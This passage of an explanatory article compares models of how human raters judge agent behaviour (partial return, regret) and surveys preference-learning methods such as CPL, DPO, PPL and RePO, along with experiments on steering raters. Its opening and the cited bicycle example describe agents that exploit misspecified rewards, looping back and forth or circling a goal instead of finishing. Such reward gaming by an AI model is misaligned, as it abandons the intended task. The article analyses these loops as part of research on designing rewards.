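If the robot receives action values as rewards, it gets 17 each time it steps back and forward, compared with 10 for finishing, so it never finishes. If it receives optimal advantages, the same loop gives it −2, as it does under the true rewards. The advantage of stepping back includes the value of the square the robot reaches, 9, minus the value of the square it leaves, 10.

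Subtracting the starting value also removes the trap in the three-state example. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, staying in the intermediate state has an optimal advantage of about −2.1 per step, while always moving on has an advantage of zero. An agent rewarded with exact advantages would therefore leave.

Marklund and colleagues cite a much older example with the same explanation. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent that learned to steer a bicycle. It received a reward for getting closer to its goal, and learned to ride around the goal at varying distances. An equal penalty for moving away would have cancelled the reward for getting closer.

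Comparisons from a shared starting state cannot show whether the learned scores include this subtraction. At the square next to the goal, finishing scores 2 more than stepping back whether the scores are action values (10 and 8) or advantages (0 and −2). Adding the same number to every action's score at one square leaves the predicted answers unchanged, and the number can differ from square to square. These comparisons therefore leave one constant undetermined for each state, whereas comparisons across different starting states would leave only one for the whole task.

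The answers do not determine those constants, so something else must. In Marklund and colleagues' theorem, the form of the learned reward determines them. This reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, so it cannot subtract a different amount for each state the agent leaves. This creates a problem even when the rater judges by regret. In a deterministic task, she answers comparisons that share a starting state just as a rater who judges by bootstrapped return would, so the same algorithm would learn the value function from her.

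Comparing clips that start in different states helps if the rater judges by regret, because we can infer from her answers how much to subtract from the learned scores in each state. If she judges by bootstrapped return, the same comparisons push the scores towards action values, and the agent can still accumulate reward by repeating the loop.

People seem to fall between the two. With the weights fitted to their answers in the delivery experiment (1 for the reward, 0.94 for the end value and −0.53 for the start value), stepping back in the small example scores about 2.2 and stepping forward about 3.6. A loop of both steps totals 5.8, compared with 4.7 for finishing, so the robot would still keep going back and forth.

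That calculation applies the weights well outside the task they came from. The partial-return algorithm produced near-optimal driving when it learned from enough of those same people's answers, including comparisons with clips that ended early. One likely reason is that its reward function had only a few numbers to adjust, such as the reward for a coin or a roadblock, and could not reward the van simply for being near its destination. A neural network that learns rewards from images of a game can recognise places near a goal, such as the top of a ladder.

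## Learning a policy without a reward function, and what this means for language models

If people's answers show how far each action falls short of the best one, a designer does not need a reward function. In the simplest method, which Knox and colleagues call "greedy Â*", the agent takes the action with the highest learned advantage in each state.

Finding the highest-scoring action is easy on a grid with four moves, but hard for a robot arm, which chooses from a continuous range of movements, or a language model, which chooses from more possible replies than a computer could list. A function fitted to the answers without constraints also may not be a valid advantage function for any set of rewards. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems by training the policy directly on the comparisons.

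### From advantages to probabilities

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) uses a variant of reinforcement learning called maximum-entropy control. At each step the agent receives its reward plus a bonus of −α log π(a|s), which is larger for actions it rarely takes. The temperature, α, sets how much this bonus for varied behaviour counts. The best policy then favours good actions but gives every action some probability:

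π*(a|s) = exp(Q*(s,a)/α) / Σ exp(Q*(s,b)/α), summed over all actions b

The state value in this variant is α times the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. Substituting it gives

π*(a|s) = exp([Q*(s,a) − V*(s)]/α) = exp(A*(s,a)/α)

and therefore

A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s)

So the optimal advantage of an action is the temperature times the logarithm of the probability that the best policy takes it. On the map with three routes, with α = 1, the numbers are:

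| First step of | Action value | Probability under the best policy | Logarithm of that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | −2 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| Detour | −4 | 0.12 | −2.13 |
| Muddy route | −10 | 0.0003 | −8.13 |

Without the bonus, the optimal advantages were 0, −2 and −8. The bonus lowers all three by 0.13 because it raises the value of the start square, but the gaps between them stay the same.

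Hejna and colleagues put α log π in place of A* in the regret model. A clip's score becomes

score(σ) = Σ γᵗ α log π(aₜ|sₜ)

and the logistic rule turns the difference between two scores into a probability, as before. The algorithm then adjusts the policy until the raters' choices become as likely as possible. Suppose a rater prefers the first step of the direct route to the first step of the detour. A policy that chooses all three routes equally often predicts her answer with probability 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The policy in the table predicts it with probability 0.88, for a loss of 0.13. This is ordinary supervised learning, with no reward function, value estimates or trial and error.

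The method also removes the arbitrary constant that causes reward cycles when an algorithm treats learned advantages as rewards. The probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to 1, so their logarithms cannot all rise by the same amount. Hejna and colleagues prove that the learned policy is always optimal for some reward function. The policy is optimal for the rater's own reward function if she follows the regret formula and gives unlimited answers.

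With limited data, many policies fit the raters' answers equally well. Suppose a rater prefers action A to action B, and no clip shows action C. A policy that chooses A, B and C with probabilities of 40, 20 and 40 per cent has the same loss as one with 60, 30 and 10 per cent, because both make A twice as likely as B. But the first policy chooses C far more often, even though the data contain no examples of it. Hejna and colleagues discourage this by multiplying the rejected clip's score by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the losses become 0.75 and 0.65, so training favours the second policy, which mostly keeps to actions in the data.

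### Robot arms and a few hundred human answers

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, such as pressing a button or opening a drawer. They recorded 2,500 attempts at each task by a policy that succeeded about half the time, and took 64-step clips from the recordings. Instead of human raters, they used a program that had learned to succeed every time to select the clip with less estimated regret. The experiment therefore tests whether the loss works for raters who judge by regret, but doesn't test whether people judge that way.

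The main baseline was P-IQL, which fits a reward function under the partial-return assumption and then runs reinforcement learning on it. When the learners received the positions of the arm and the objects, and each clip appeared in only one comparison, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. When they received camera images instead, CPL and P-IQL performed about equally. When every pair of clips was compared, CPL did better than P-IQL on four of the image tasks and matched it on a fifth. On images, CPL trained in 10.2 hours with 2.1 million parameters, while P-IQL took 16.5 hours and had 9.6 million.

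A smaller experiment used 100 or 500 real human preferences about simulated walking and hopping robots. Because this was so little data, Hejna and colleagues first trained a model to predict the person's choice between whole clips, then used it to label many more pairs. The table compares the resulting scores (higher is better) with P-IQL and with Preference Transformer, another method that learns rewards first:

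| Robot and recordings | Human answers | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium and expert runs | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, runs from training | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium and expert runs | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, runs from training | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Hejna and colleagues suspect that CPL did badly in the second row because those answers came from one person who was following rules planned in advance, and so may not have judged by regret. They may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result. The four results are mixed and come partly from a model's labels, so they are weak evidence of how people judge.

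### The price of having no rewards

Without a reward function, a learner cannot easily adapt when the world changes. CPL would teach the robot to take the bridge rather than the main road. If someone then closed the correct turn at the fork, the bridge route would take ten steps and the main road four, but the policy would still favour the bridge because its probabilities reflect the old layout. A robot that had learned "−1 per step" could recalculate and take the main road.

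Knox and colleagues mention this kind of generalisation as a reason to learn rewards for language models too. Another reason is that a model with a reward function could improve from the long-term results of its own conversations. But learning rewards from regret-based answers takes a lot of computation, and Hejna and colleagues point out that researchers had tested the existing methods only on simple grids.

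CPL still needs the rater's discount factor when clips have several steps, because its score gives later steps less weight. The discount factor is unnecessary only when each clip contains a single action, as is usual in language model training.

### One reply as one action

In the standard method, people compare two replies to the same prompt, and an algorithm fits a scoring function to their choices, assuming that those choices reflect partial return. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to write higher-scoring replies. OpenAI used this approach for ChatGPT, and Meta used it for Llama 2. Training treats the whole reply as one action and ignores the scores of the model's later replies in the conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that this amounts to setting the discount factor, γ, to zero.

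If the scores are rewards, setting γ = 0 needs a justification, and Knox and colleagues find none. Suppose a user asks a vague question. A chatbot can guess what she means, which gets a reward of 1 and ends the conversation, or ask a clarifying question, which gets 0 now and 2 on the next turn. A rater who reports reward prefers the guess, so a chatbot trained with γ = 0 learns to guess. But asking is better if the next turn counts for more than half as much as the present one.

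A rater who judges by regret, and who cares equally about both turns, prefers the clarifying question, which has an optimal advantage of 0, to the guess, which has −1. The chatbot only has to choose the reply with the highest score, because the rater has already taken the next turn into account. Exact optimal advantages lead to the same policy at any discount factor, so setting γ to zero does no harm. The designer can run the same code as before but interpret its output as optimal advantage instead of reward, and no longer needs an unexplained assumption to justify this setting.

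This is a good argument that the standard method makes more sense under regret, but it isn't evidence that raters judge that way. The method would be equally justified if raters ranked replies to the same prompt by their long-run consequences in some other way, such as by bootstrapped return with accurate forecasts. It would not be justified if raters had poor foresight, because training on single replies would pass their errors on to the model. Shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment, for example, rated a chatbot well until they learned what they had bought.

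A language model writes each reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the training algorithm often treats this as a sequence of decisions with no reward until the last token. But the person responds only to the finished reply, so the whole sequence amounts to one action. The method can therefore plan to the end of a reply without accounting for the rest of the conversation.

### Direct preference optimisation

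Many developers skip the scoring function and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and others introduced in 2023. It trains the language model on the comparisons directly, as CPL trains a robot's policy. In place of the bonus for varied behaviour, it has a penalty for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, which is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The derivation for CPL then gives

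A*(s,a) = α log [π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]

Putting this into the regret model for two replies, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x gives DPO's formula:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d₁ − d₂)), where d = α log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

For example, suppose the reference model gives reply y₁ a probability of 0.2 and reply y₂ a probability of 0.4, and training swaps the two probabilities. This makes y₁ twice as likely as before and y₂ half as likely. With α = 1, the trained model predicts a probability of 0.8 that a rater prefers y₁.

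Rafailov and his co-authors derived the formula from rewards, without mentioning regret. Starting from regret gives the same formula because a conversation that ends after one reply has no later rewards, so the reply's action value is its reward. Its optimal advantage is that reward minus V*(x), and V*(x) cancels because it is the same for both replies. Hejna and colleagues describe DPO as a special case of CPL in which each clip has one step and both clips start in the same state. The reward and regret readings produce the same model from such data, so DPO's success with single replies isn't evidence for either reading over the other.

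Longer conversations can separate them. Rearranging the definition of the optimal advantage gives the reward for each turn:

r(s,a) = A*(s,a) + V*(s) − γV*(s′), averaged over the possible next states

If chance plays no part, the values of the intermediate states cancel when the turns of a conversation are added up, with or without discounting. The total reward then equals the total of the log ratios plus the value of the first state, minus the (discounted) value of the last. A designer who extends DPO by adding up the log ratios is therefore using the right score for a rater who judges by regret. The same sum is right for a rater who judges by partial return only in certain cases:

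| What the rater compares | Is the sum of log ratios right under partial return? |
|---|---|
| Single replies to one prompt, after which the conversation ends | Yes |
| Complete conversations with the same opening and a fully predictable user | Yes |
| Complete conversations with the same opening and an unpredictable user | No, because reward also depends on luck |
| Excerpts that start or stop at different points | Generally no, because the values of the first and last states don't cancel |

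A language model acting as an agent deals with unpredictable users, websites and files. Suppose one agent deletes a folder without looking inside and the folder turns out to be empty, while another checks first. A rater who judges by reward may prefer the first agent because it finished sooner, but one who judges by regret prefers the second if the risk justified checking. For long tasks, a designer therefore has to know how the raters are judging.

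Hejna and colleagues suggested using CPL for multi-turn conversations, but in 2023 they knew of no dataset of multi-step preferences for language models.

### Labelling clips with the policy that produced them

CPL scores each action as if the best possible behaviour followed it. A rater may instead expect the robot to carry on in its usual way. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, build this into the score by recording which policy, π, produced each clip. They call their score regret too, but define it as

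V*(s) − Q^π(s,a)

This score is the best possible value minus the value the robot's own policy will achieve after the action. For a robot that always takes the wrong turn after the bridge, stepping onto the bridge scores −2 − (−10) = 8. For one that takes the correct turn, the same step scores 0. The main road scores 2 for either robot. A rater who judges this way prefers lower scores, and so ranks the second robot's clip first, the main road second and the first robot's clip last.

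CPL would see two contradictory answers about the same pair of actions. Cho and colleagues call this *likelihood mismatch*, because the algorithm attributes to chance a difference that comes from the robots' habits. Policy-labelled preference learning (PPL) can explain both answers. It splits the score into two parts:

V*(s) − Q^π(s,a) = [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)] + [Q*(s,a) − Q^π(s,a)] = −α log π*(a|s) + αD

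The first part is the one CPL uses. The second, D, adds up how far the robot's policy departs from the best one at each later step. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If a policy always takes the same action, the divergence at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the best policy gives that action. At the fork, with α = 1, the best policy takes the wrong turn with probability about 0.0003. The negative logarithm of that is 8, which matches the eight extra steps.

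In training, PPL makes the actions in the preferred clip more likely. It also moves the learned policy towards what the preferred robot did afterwards and away from what the rejected one did. To save computation, it uses the later steps of the clip as a sample of each robot's behaviour. With a look-ahead of zero steps, PPL becomes CPL.

Under this definition, the same mistake can count more than once in a longer clip. If the first robot crosses the bridge and then takes the wrong turn, each of the two steps scores 8, for a total of 16, although the robot lost only eight steps. The sum of optimal advantages counts the mistake once. PPL's practical version reduces this effect by averaging over the later steps, but whether people judge clips this way is an open question.

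Cho and colleagues tested PPL on the same six MetaWorld tasks, again with simulated raters. In the hardest version, the recordings came from a mixture of policies that succeeded 20 and 50 per cent of the time, and each clip appeared in only one comparison. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Task | CPL | P-IQL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 18.0 | 48.0 | 83.8 |
| Button press | 50.8 | 71.0 | 83.5 |
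| Door open | 18.5 | 44.1 | 34.3 |
| Drawer open | 32.1 | 47.5 | 60.8 |
| Plate slide | 67.3 | 72.0 | 71.2 |
| Sweep into | 55.5 | 64.3 | 63.3 |

Across this and three other versions of the data, PPL did better than CPL in 22 of 24 comparisons. It did better than P-IQL in only 14 of 24, though it needs only about 6 per cent as many parameters. The policy labels help the algorithm. When Cho and colleagues replaced the true labels with a guess that each robot would always repeat what it did in the clip, performance fell slightly on recordings from one kind of policy and substantially on mixed recordings.

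P-IQL also beat CPL in 23 of the 24 comparisons, whereas Hejna and colleagues had found that CPL did better on most tasks. Cho and colleagues reran CPL with their own labels, which they say may be noisier than the originals. The ranking of these methods apparently depends on details of the simulated rater, so it is weak evidence about real raters.

### RePO and steps of reasoning

Two of the same researchers, working with others, have applied this idea to language models. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead. They cite research in psychology on how people imagine future outcomes and alternatives. Their method, regret-based preference optimisation (RePO), uses the same definition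 of regret as PPL, with DPO's reference model added. Each step o of a solution, given the text q before it, has the score

α { log [π(o|q) / π_ref(o|q)] + average of log [π / μ] over the later steps }

where μ is the model that wrote the solution. The first term is DPO's. The second is higher if the model in training would also be likely to write the rest of the solution. A simpler version, RePO_det, leaves out μ for cases where the designer doesn't know which model wrote the text or can't run it.

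For general chat, Kim and colleagues trained on about 16,000 synthetic preferences between replies from four language models. For mathematics, they used about 69,000 pairs made up of a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. They compared RePO with DPO and with KTO, which learns from separate "good" and "bad" labels and assumes that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. Two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, gave these results:

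| Test | Model | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat, win rate in %) | 1.7B | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| | 4B | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics, % correct) | 1.7B | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| | 4B | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| MATH (competition problems, % correct) | 1.7B | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| | 4B | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

RePO beat DPO in every row. On another chat test, AlpacaEval 2, the larger model's length-adjusted win rate was 55.1 per cent with RePO and 32.9 per cent with DPO. The gain on MATH is less certain, because Kim and colleagues later reported 63.7 per cent for the larger model trained with DPO, which would cut RePO's lead from about nine points to two. KTO also does about as well as RePO without assuming anything about regret, so we can't attribute the gains over DPO specifically to regret.

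RePO_det had mixed results on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. RePO_det raised the model's score on MATH from 42.2 to 46.5 per cent, while DPO lowered it to 34.6. But on GSM8K, RePO_det lowered the score from 82.0 to 80.4.

None of this training data records a human judgement, and language models judged the chat tests. The "steps" are parts of a single answer, so the experiments do not cover conversations of several turns. The experiments therefore show that the loss can train a capable model, but they do not test the psychological claim behind it.

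Kim and colleagues come closest to that claim in an experiment with unfinished solutions. They removed the last 16 to 80 tokens, including the answer, from correct solutions and labelled the shortened versions as worse than the originals. Adding 30,000 such pairs raised the smaller model's GSM8K score under DPO from 72.6 to 77.7 per cent, but hardly changed it under RePO, where it stayed above 80. They conclude that RePO already contains a preference for finished solutions that DPO has to learn from extra data, and they regard this preference as typical of human judgement. But they assigned these labels by rule. A rater who only checked for a correct final answer would give the same labels, without imagining how the solution might continue or comparing it with a better one.

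## How the question asked and the training of raters change the signal

Methods such as CPL and RePO change the algorithm to suit the way people are thought to judge. A designer can instead get people to judge the way the algorithm already assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. They displayed a score beside each clip, taught people a rule for judging, or changed only the wording of the question.

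As in the 2022 delivery experiment, the researchers first taught subjects the rewards of a small grid world and then had them compare pairs of short clips. Each experiment had a control group and two groups that the researchers tried to steer towards different formulas, usually partial return and regret. They checked whether the steered answers fitted the intended formula better than the control group's answers, and whether an algorithm that assumed this formula learned better rewards from the steered answers.

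They measured fit by cross-entropy loss and by the share of answers that match what the formula predicts for raters who never make mistakes. They judged the learned rewards as in 2022, by how often the resulting policy was near-optimal. They did not test those counts for significance, so the last column of the table gives only the direction of the difference.

| What the researchers changed | Intended formula | Matching answers, control group | Matching answers, steered group | Learned rewards, compared with control |
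|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed a score | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better, but equal with the most data |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Taught a rule, then used the same task | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Taught a rule, then used a new task | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Changed the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
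| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Changed the question in a task with chance | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

### Displaying the score

In the first experiment, 39 subjects saw each clip's partial return while comparing clips, 43 saw its regret (labelled "opportunity cost"), and 42 saw neither. All three groups answered the question "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to use the displayed numbers.

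Both displays moved people's choices towards the number on the screen (p < 0.01), but about a quarter of the answers still did not match it.

A designer could not use this method in practice, because calculating the scores requires the rewards that the algorithm is supposed to learn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present it as a proof of concept that tests how far people's answers can shift when they have all the information a formula needs.

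The effect on learned rewards is harder to interpret because the groups did not judge the same pairs. The partial-return algorithm depends on pairs in which one clip ends the trip early. These made up about 46 per cent of the pairs the partial-return group judged, but only 21 per cent of the control group's. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from more useful pairs, not from the display.

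### Teaching people a rule

The second experiment avoided this problem by giving every group the same 500 pairs. Each group had ten subjects, who judged 50 pairs each. Both clips in a pair started from the same square.

The researchers taught one group to judge by the "score so far", which is partial return. They taught another to judge by the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. When clips share a start, this second score gives the same ranking as regret. Subjects calculated these quantities for sample clips and got feedback on their answers. The subjects also compared six practice pairs in their own way, six after learning the rule, and six more after a warning about how not to judge. The partial-return group, for example, was warned not to favour a van just because it looked likely to score well later.

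Afterwards the trained groups answered a question that named their rule, such as "Which path has the highest score so far?". The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?". The experiment tests the training and the explicit question together, so it can't show how much the training added.

Both groups moved towards the rule they had learned (p < 0.01). These p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the tests treat each answer as a separate observation although each group's answers came from only ten people. The researchers also replaced subjects who failed checks of understanding and attention. These were nine of 19 people in each of the control and partial-return groups, but only one of 11 in the regret group. Learning to calculate the best possible final score may have helped people understand the task as a whole.

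Training towards regret led to better learned rewards, but training towards partial return did not, even though those subjects followed their rule about as closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the clips, most of which came from random driving and included too few of the early endings that the partial-return algorithm needs. If so, closer agreement between the rater and the formula couldn't make up for the missing information. To test this explanation, they added 50 artificial pairs in which one van reached its destination early, with answers calculated from the partial-return formula. The algorithm then learned near-optimal driving more often from every group's answers, which supports the explanation.

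#### Carrying the rule to a new task

A rater who learns a rule on a practice task has to apply it to other behaviour, whose rewards the designer doesn't know. In the third experiment, ten subjects per group had the same training with the delivery van and then judged clips of a spaceship travelling to Earth. The rewards were different in the new grid, where an ordinary move subtracted 5 points, a move through an asteroid field subtracted 15, and a gold nugget added 3.

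Subjects who had learned to judge by partial return also did so in the new task, and they matched the partial return formula more closely than any other group in these experiments. Subjects who had learned to judge by regret matched the regret formula no more closely than the control group did.

The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second task tired people. In a survey afterwards, the regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7, compared with 1.2 for the partial-return group. They rated their ability to work out the quantity at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0. Both differences were significant (p < 0.05), and neither appeared when subjects trained and judged in the same task.

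The second of these answers supports the explanation better than the first. A rating of 2.4 still means people found it fairly easy to focus, so the difficulty may have been the calculation itself. To calculate regret, they had to find the best route across an unfamiliar map. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of arithmetic.

They also point out that the training could change little because the control group already followed regret closely. Even with regret displayed on the screen, only about 76 per cent of answers matched it, compared with 73 per cent in the untrained spaceship group.

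The regret group's answers fitted the regret formula no better than the control group's, but they still produced better rewards. The training may have helped in some way that the measures of fit did not capture. The difference could also be chance, since there were ten people per group and no significance test.

### Changing only the question

Rewording a question takes much less work than training raters. The researchers wrote several candidate questions and chose among them by ranked vote. The control group again answered "Which path do you prefer?". The partial-return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?". Each group had nine subjects because the researchers couldn't find a tenth person for the regret group who passed the checks soon enough to be sure the pool of available people hadn't changed.

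The question about immediate outcomes shifted people's answers towards partial return, but less than training had (p < 0.05). The question about decision-making had no detectable effect (p = 0.69). People answering either question still gave some weight to where the van was at the end of each clip.

The question about decisions was more likely to matter in a task that involved chance, so the researchers added the random tunnels to the delivery grid and recruited ten subjects per group. Entering either of the two tunnels on the left of the map was a good decision, because the van was far from its destination and likely to come out nearer, while entering either of the two on the right was a mistake.

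The regret group again answered the question about decision-making. Another group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers hoped this question would make people consider both the rewards in the clip and the van's position at the end, which both count towards the change in expected return. Neither question made people's answers match its intended formula significantly more often. Answers to the question about decision-making matched regret slightly less often than the control group's did.

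The question about starting moved answers significantly towards regret, the formula it was not meant to favour. Nobody had predicted this, and it was one of many comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated before a designer relies on it. At the least, the researchers did not anticipate how their wording would affect answers.

### What people did when nobody steered them

In all four experiments that involved no chance, the control groups' answers matched regret more often than partial return, by 7 to 15 percentage points.

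The first control group is probably not new evidence, because its data seem to be largely the same as the 2022 dataset. Both had 50 subjects over two rounds of collection and 375 preferences in the second round, and their first rounds differed by only 19 preferences.

The later control groups are more useful. During their practice drives, they saw the score so far but not the opportunity cost, and this display might have drawn them towards partial return. They also answered a neutral question about which path they preferred. Regret still predicted their answers better than partial return did.

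The trained subjects' opinions support the same conclusion. They rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned on a scale from 1 to 7. People taught to judge by partial return averaged 4.2, and those taught to judge by regret averaged 6.3. However, all of them had learned that the van's aim was to earn the highest final score, and the phrase "biggest possible final score" nearly restates that aim.

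These answers can't show that people judge by regret specifically, because clips with the same start don't distinguish regret from bootstrapped return with optimal values. The tunnels could have distinguished regret from change in expected return, which the 2022 data could not, but the control group's answers matched the two formulas almost equally often. With that result and ten subjects, it remains unclear whether people judge the decision or its outcome.

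### Whether steering changes what people want

If a designer can shift people's answers by training them or rewording a question, the answers may reflect the designer's wishes more than their own. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues anticipate this objection, saying that they try to change only how a person uses her reward function to choose between clips, not the reward function itself. On this account, a rater who switches from regret to partial return still wants the van to make money but is answering a different question about it.

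The researchers also considered whether their methods had only taught subjects the rewards more thoroughly. If so, the same group's answers should have fitted every formula best. Instead, in the experiments with the display, the same-task training and the deterministic question, each formula best fitted the answers of the group steered towards it.

This makes it likely that the steering changed how people judged. It doesn't establish that their goals would stay the same outside the experiment, because the researchers assigned those goals. They told subjects what a coin, a roadblock and a sheep were worth, removed people who had not understood, and scored the learned rewards against the same values. Subjects had no reason to revise these values when a question was worded differently. The experiments also didn't measure what subjects themselves cared about, so they could not have detected a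 change in it.

Suppose instead that a woman compares two ways for a robot to tidy her desk, and has never considered whether she minds it moving her papers. A question about immediate outcomes may lead her to value a clear desk, while one about good decisions may lead her to value being able to find things later. Her answers would differ because the questions helped to form her goal.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is common when people judge language models on questions of value. They draw on behavioural research to distinguish preferences people already hold from preferences they construct on the spot and from answers that reflect no preference. In two datasets of human ratings, they found that removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifted average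 ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

They accept that people often have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better, and driving a van for profit is closer to that case. The argument by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues is therefore convincing when a person already has a clear goal, but someone who has not yet formed one has no finished reward function for the designer to leave unchanged.

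Ghafouri and colleagues treat a preference as more likely to be genuine if it stays the same under equivalent wordings. The questions about immediate outcomes and good decisions are not equivalent, so a rater can sensibly answer them differently. If a van collects a coin now but loses time later, she may prefer its immediate outcome but not its decision. Steering her this way does not distort the meaning of her answer as long as the algorithm interprets it as an answer to the question she saw.

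How much designers may steer raters also depends on why they consulted them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement, provide independent evidence about some fact, or have authority of their own. In the first role, designers may teach raters a rule, as an employer may train staff to apply a standard. In the second, teaching a rule is acceptable if it helps raters report what they know, but not if it tells them what to find. Designers have the least room to steer in the third, because raters whose judgement has authority should have some say in how they express it.

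### People who know they are training a machine

Raters can also change their answers without being told to. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so a player who only wants money should accept any positive amount. Participants responded to offers from other people or from an AI, and some believed their choices would train an AI to play.

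Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants and stakes of $1 to $6, according to WashU, the researchers' university. Participants who thought they were training an AI were consistently more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when this cost them money. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people change their behaviour to teach the AI routines they want it to have, so designers can't assume that training data records what people would otherwise do.

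A player who rejects an unfair offer in the ultimatum game gives up money in that round, perhaps to teach a rule about such offers. A designer who treats each choice as a report of the player's own payoff would misread the rejection. People similarly praised Ho and colleagues' virtual dog to tell it something, but the ultimatum game player provides an example to copy instead of grading the machine's behaviour.

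The researchers did not ask participants about their motives. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool cautions that people may not have been thinking about the future, and that the set-up may only have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, ran three further experiments to investigate whether the change in behaviour is an intuitive response driven by social norms or a deliberate attempt to gain something.

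In the 2024 studies, participants kept rejecting unfair offers after learning that their choices no longer trained anything. Kool describes this as habit formation. The result shows that the effect of training a machine can outlast the training, though it doesn't show that people had come to value fairness more. It weakens any general claim that a method of collecting feedback changes only the feedback. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test whether their subjects judged differently after the study.

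### Preference labels as survey answers

Survey researchers have long had to deal with answers that depend on the wording of the question and on who responds. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that developers who collect preferences about language models are running a survey, whether or not they describe it that way. They are also doing a form of content moderation, because the answers help to decide what a model may say. (Booth is also one of the researchers behind the steering experiments.)

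D'Alonzo and colleagues point out that developers tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour, then filter out disagreements or merge them into one verdict. They examined OpenAI's public technical reports and product documents from 2017 onwards and found that developers disclose too little about these choices for outsiders to evaluate them properly. They also judge that current practice falls short of survey standards in several ways, including whom the raters are supposed to represent and whether a question measures what it is meant to.

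Both problems arise in the steering experiments. The researchers recruited 60 people for the three groups that tested the wording of the question in the deterministic task, then removed 33 of them. The results therefore describe people who understood the grid well and paid attention. Such people may be the right sample for testing a formula, but they would be a poor sample of the public.

It is harder to check whether a question measures the right thing than whether raters answer it consistently, because a careful rater can give consistent answers to the wrong question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. If each rater keeps to one meaning, asking them the same question twice won't reveal the difference.

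The same is true of partial return and regret. A rater who always judges the decisions in a clip would pass any consistency test, yet an algorithm that assumed partial return would misinterpret her ratings whenever a good decision led to a poor outcome. On the delivery grid, researchers can detect this error because they know the true rewards. For a chatbot, they would need other methods, such as asking raters to explain their choices or comparing their answers to differently worded questions.

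Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest using such differences by collecting separate sets of answers to different questions. An algorithm given the question behind each answer could then learn both that winning a lottery is better than losing and that buying the ticket was a mistake. This requires questions that reliably draw out different judgements, and the question written to make people judge decisions did not do so in either experiment.
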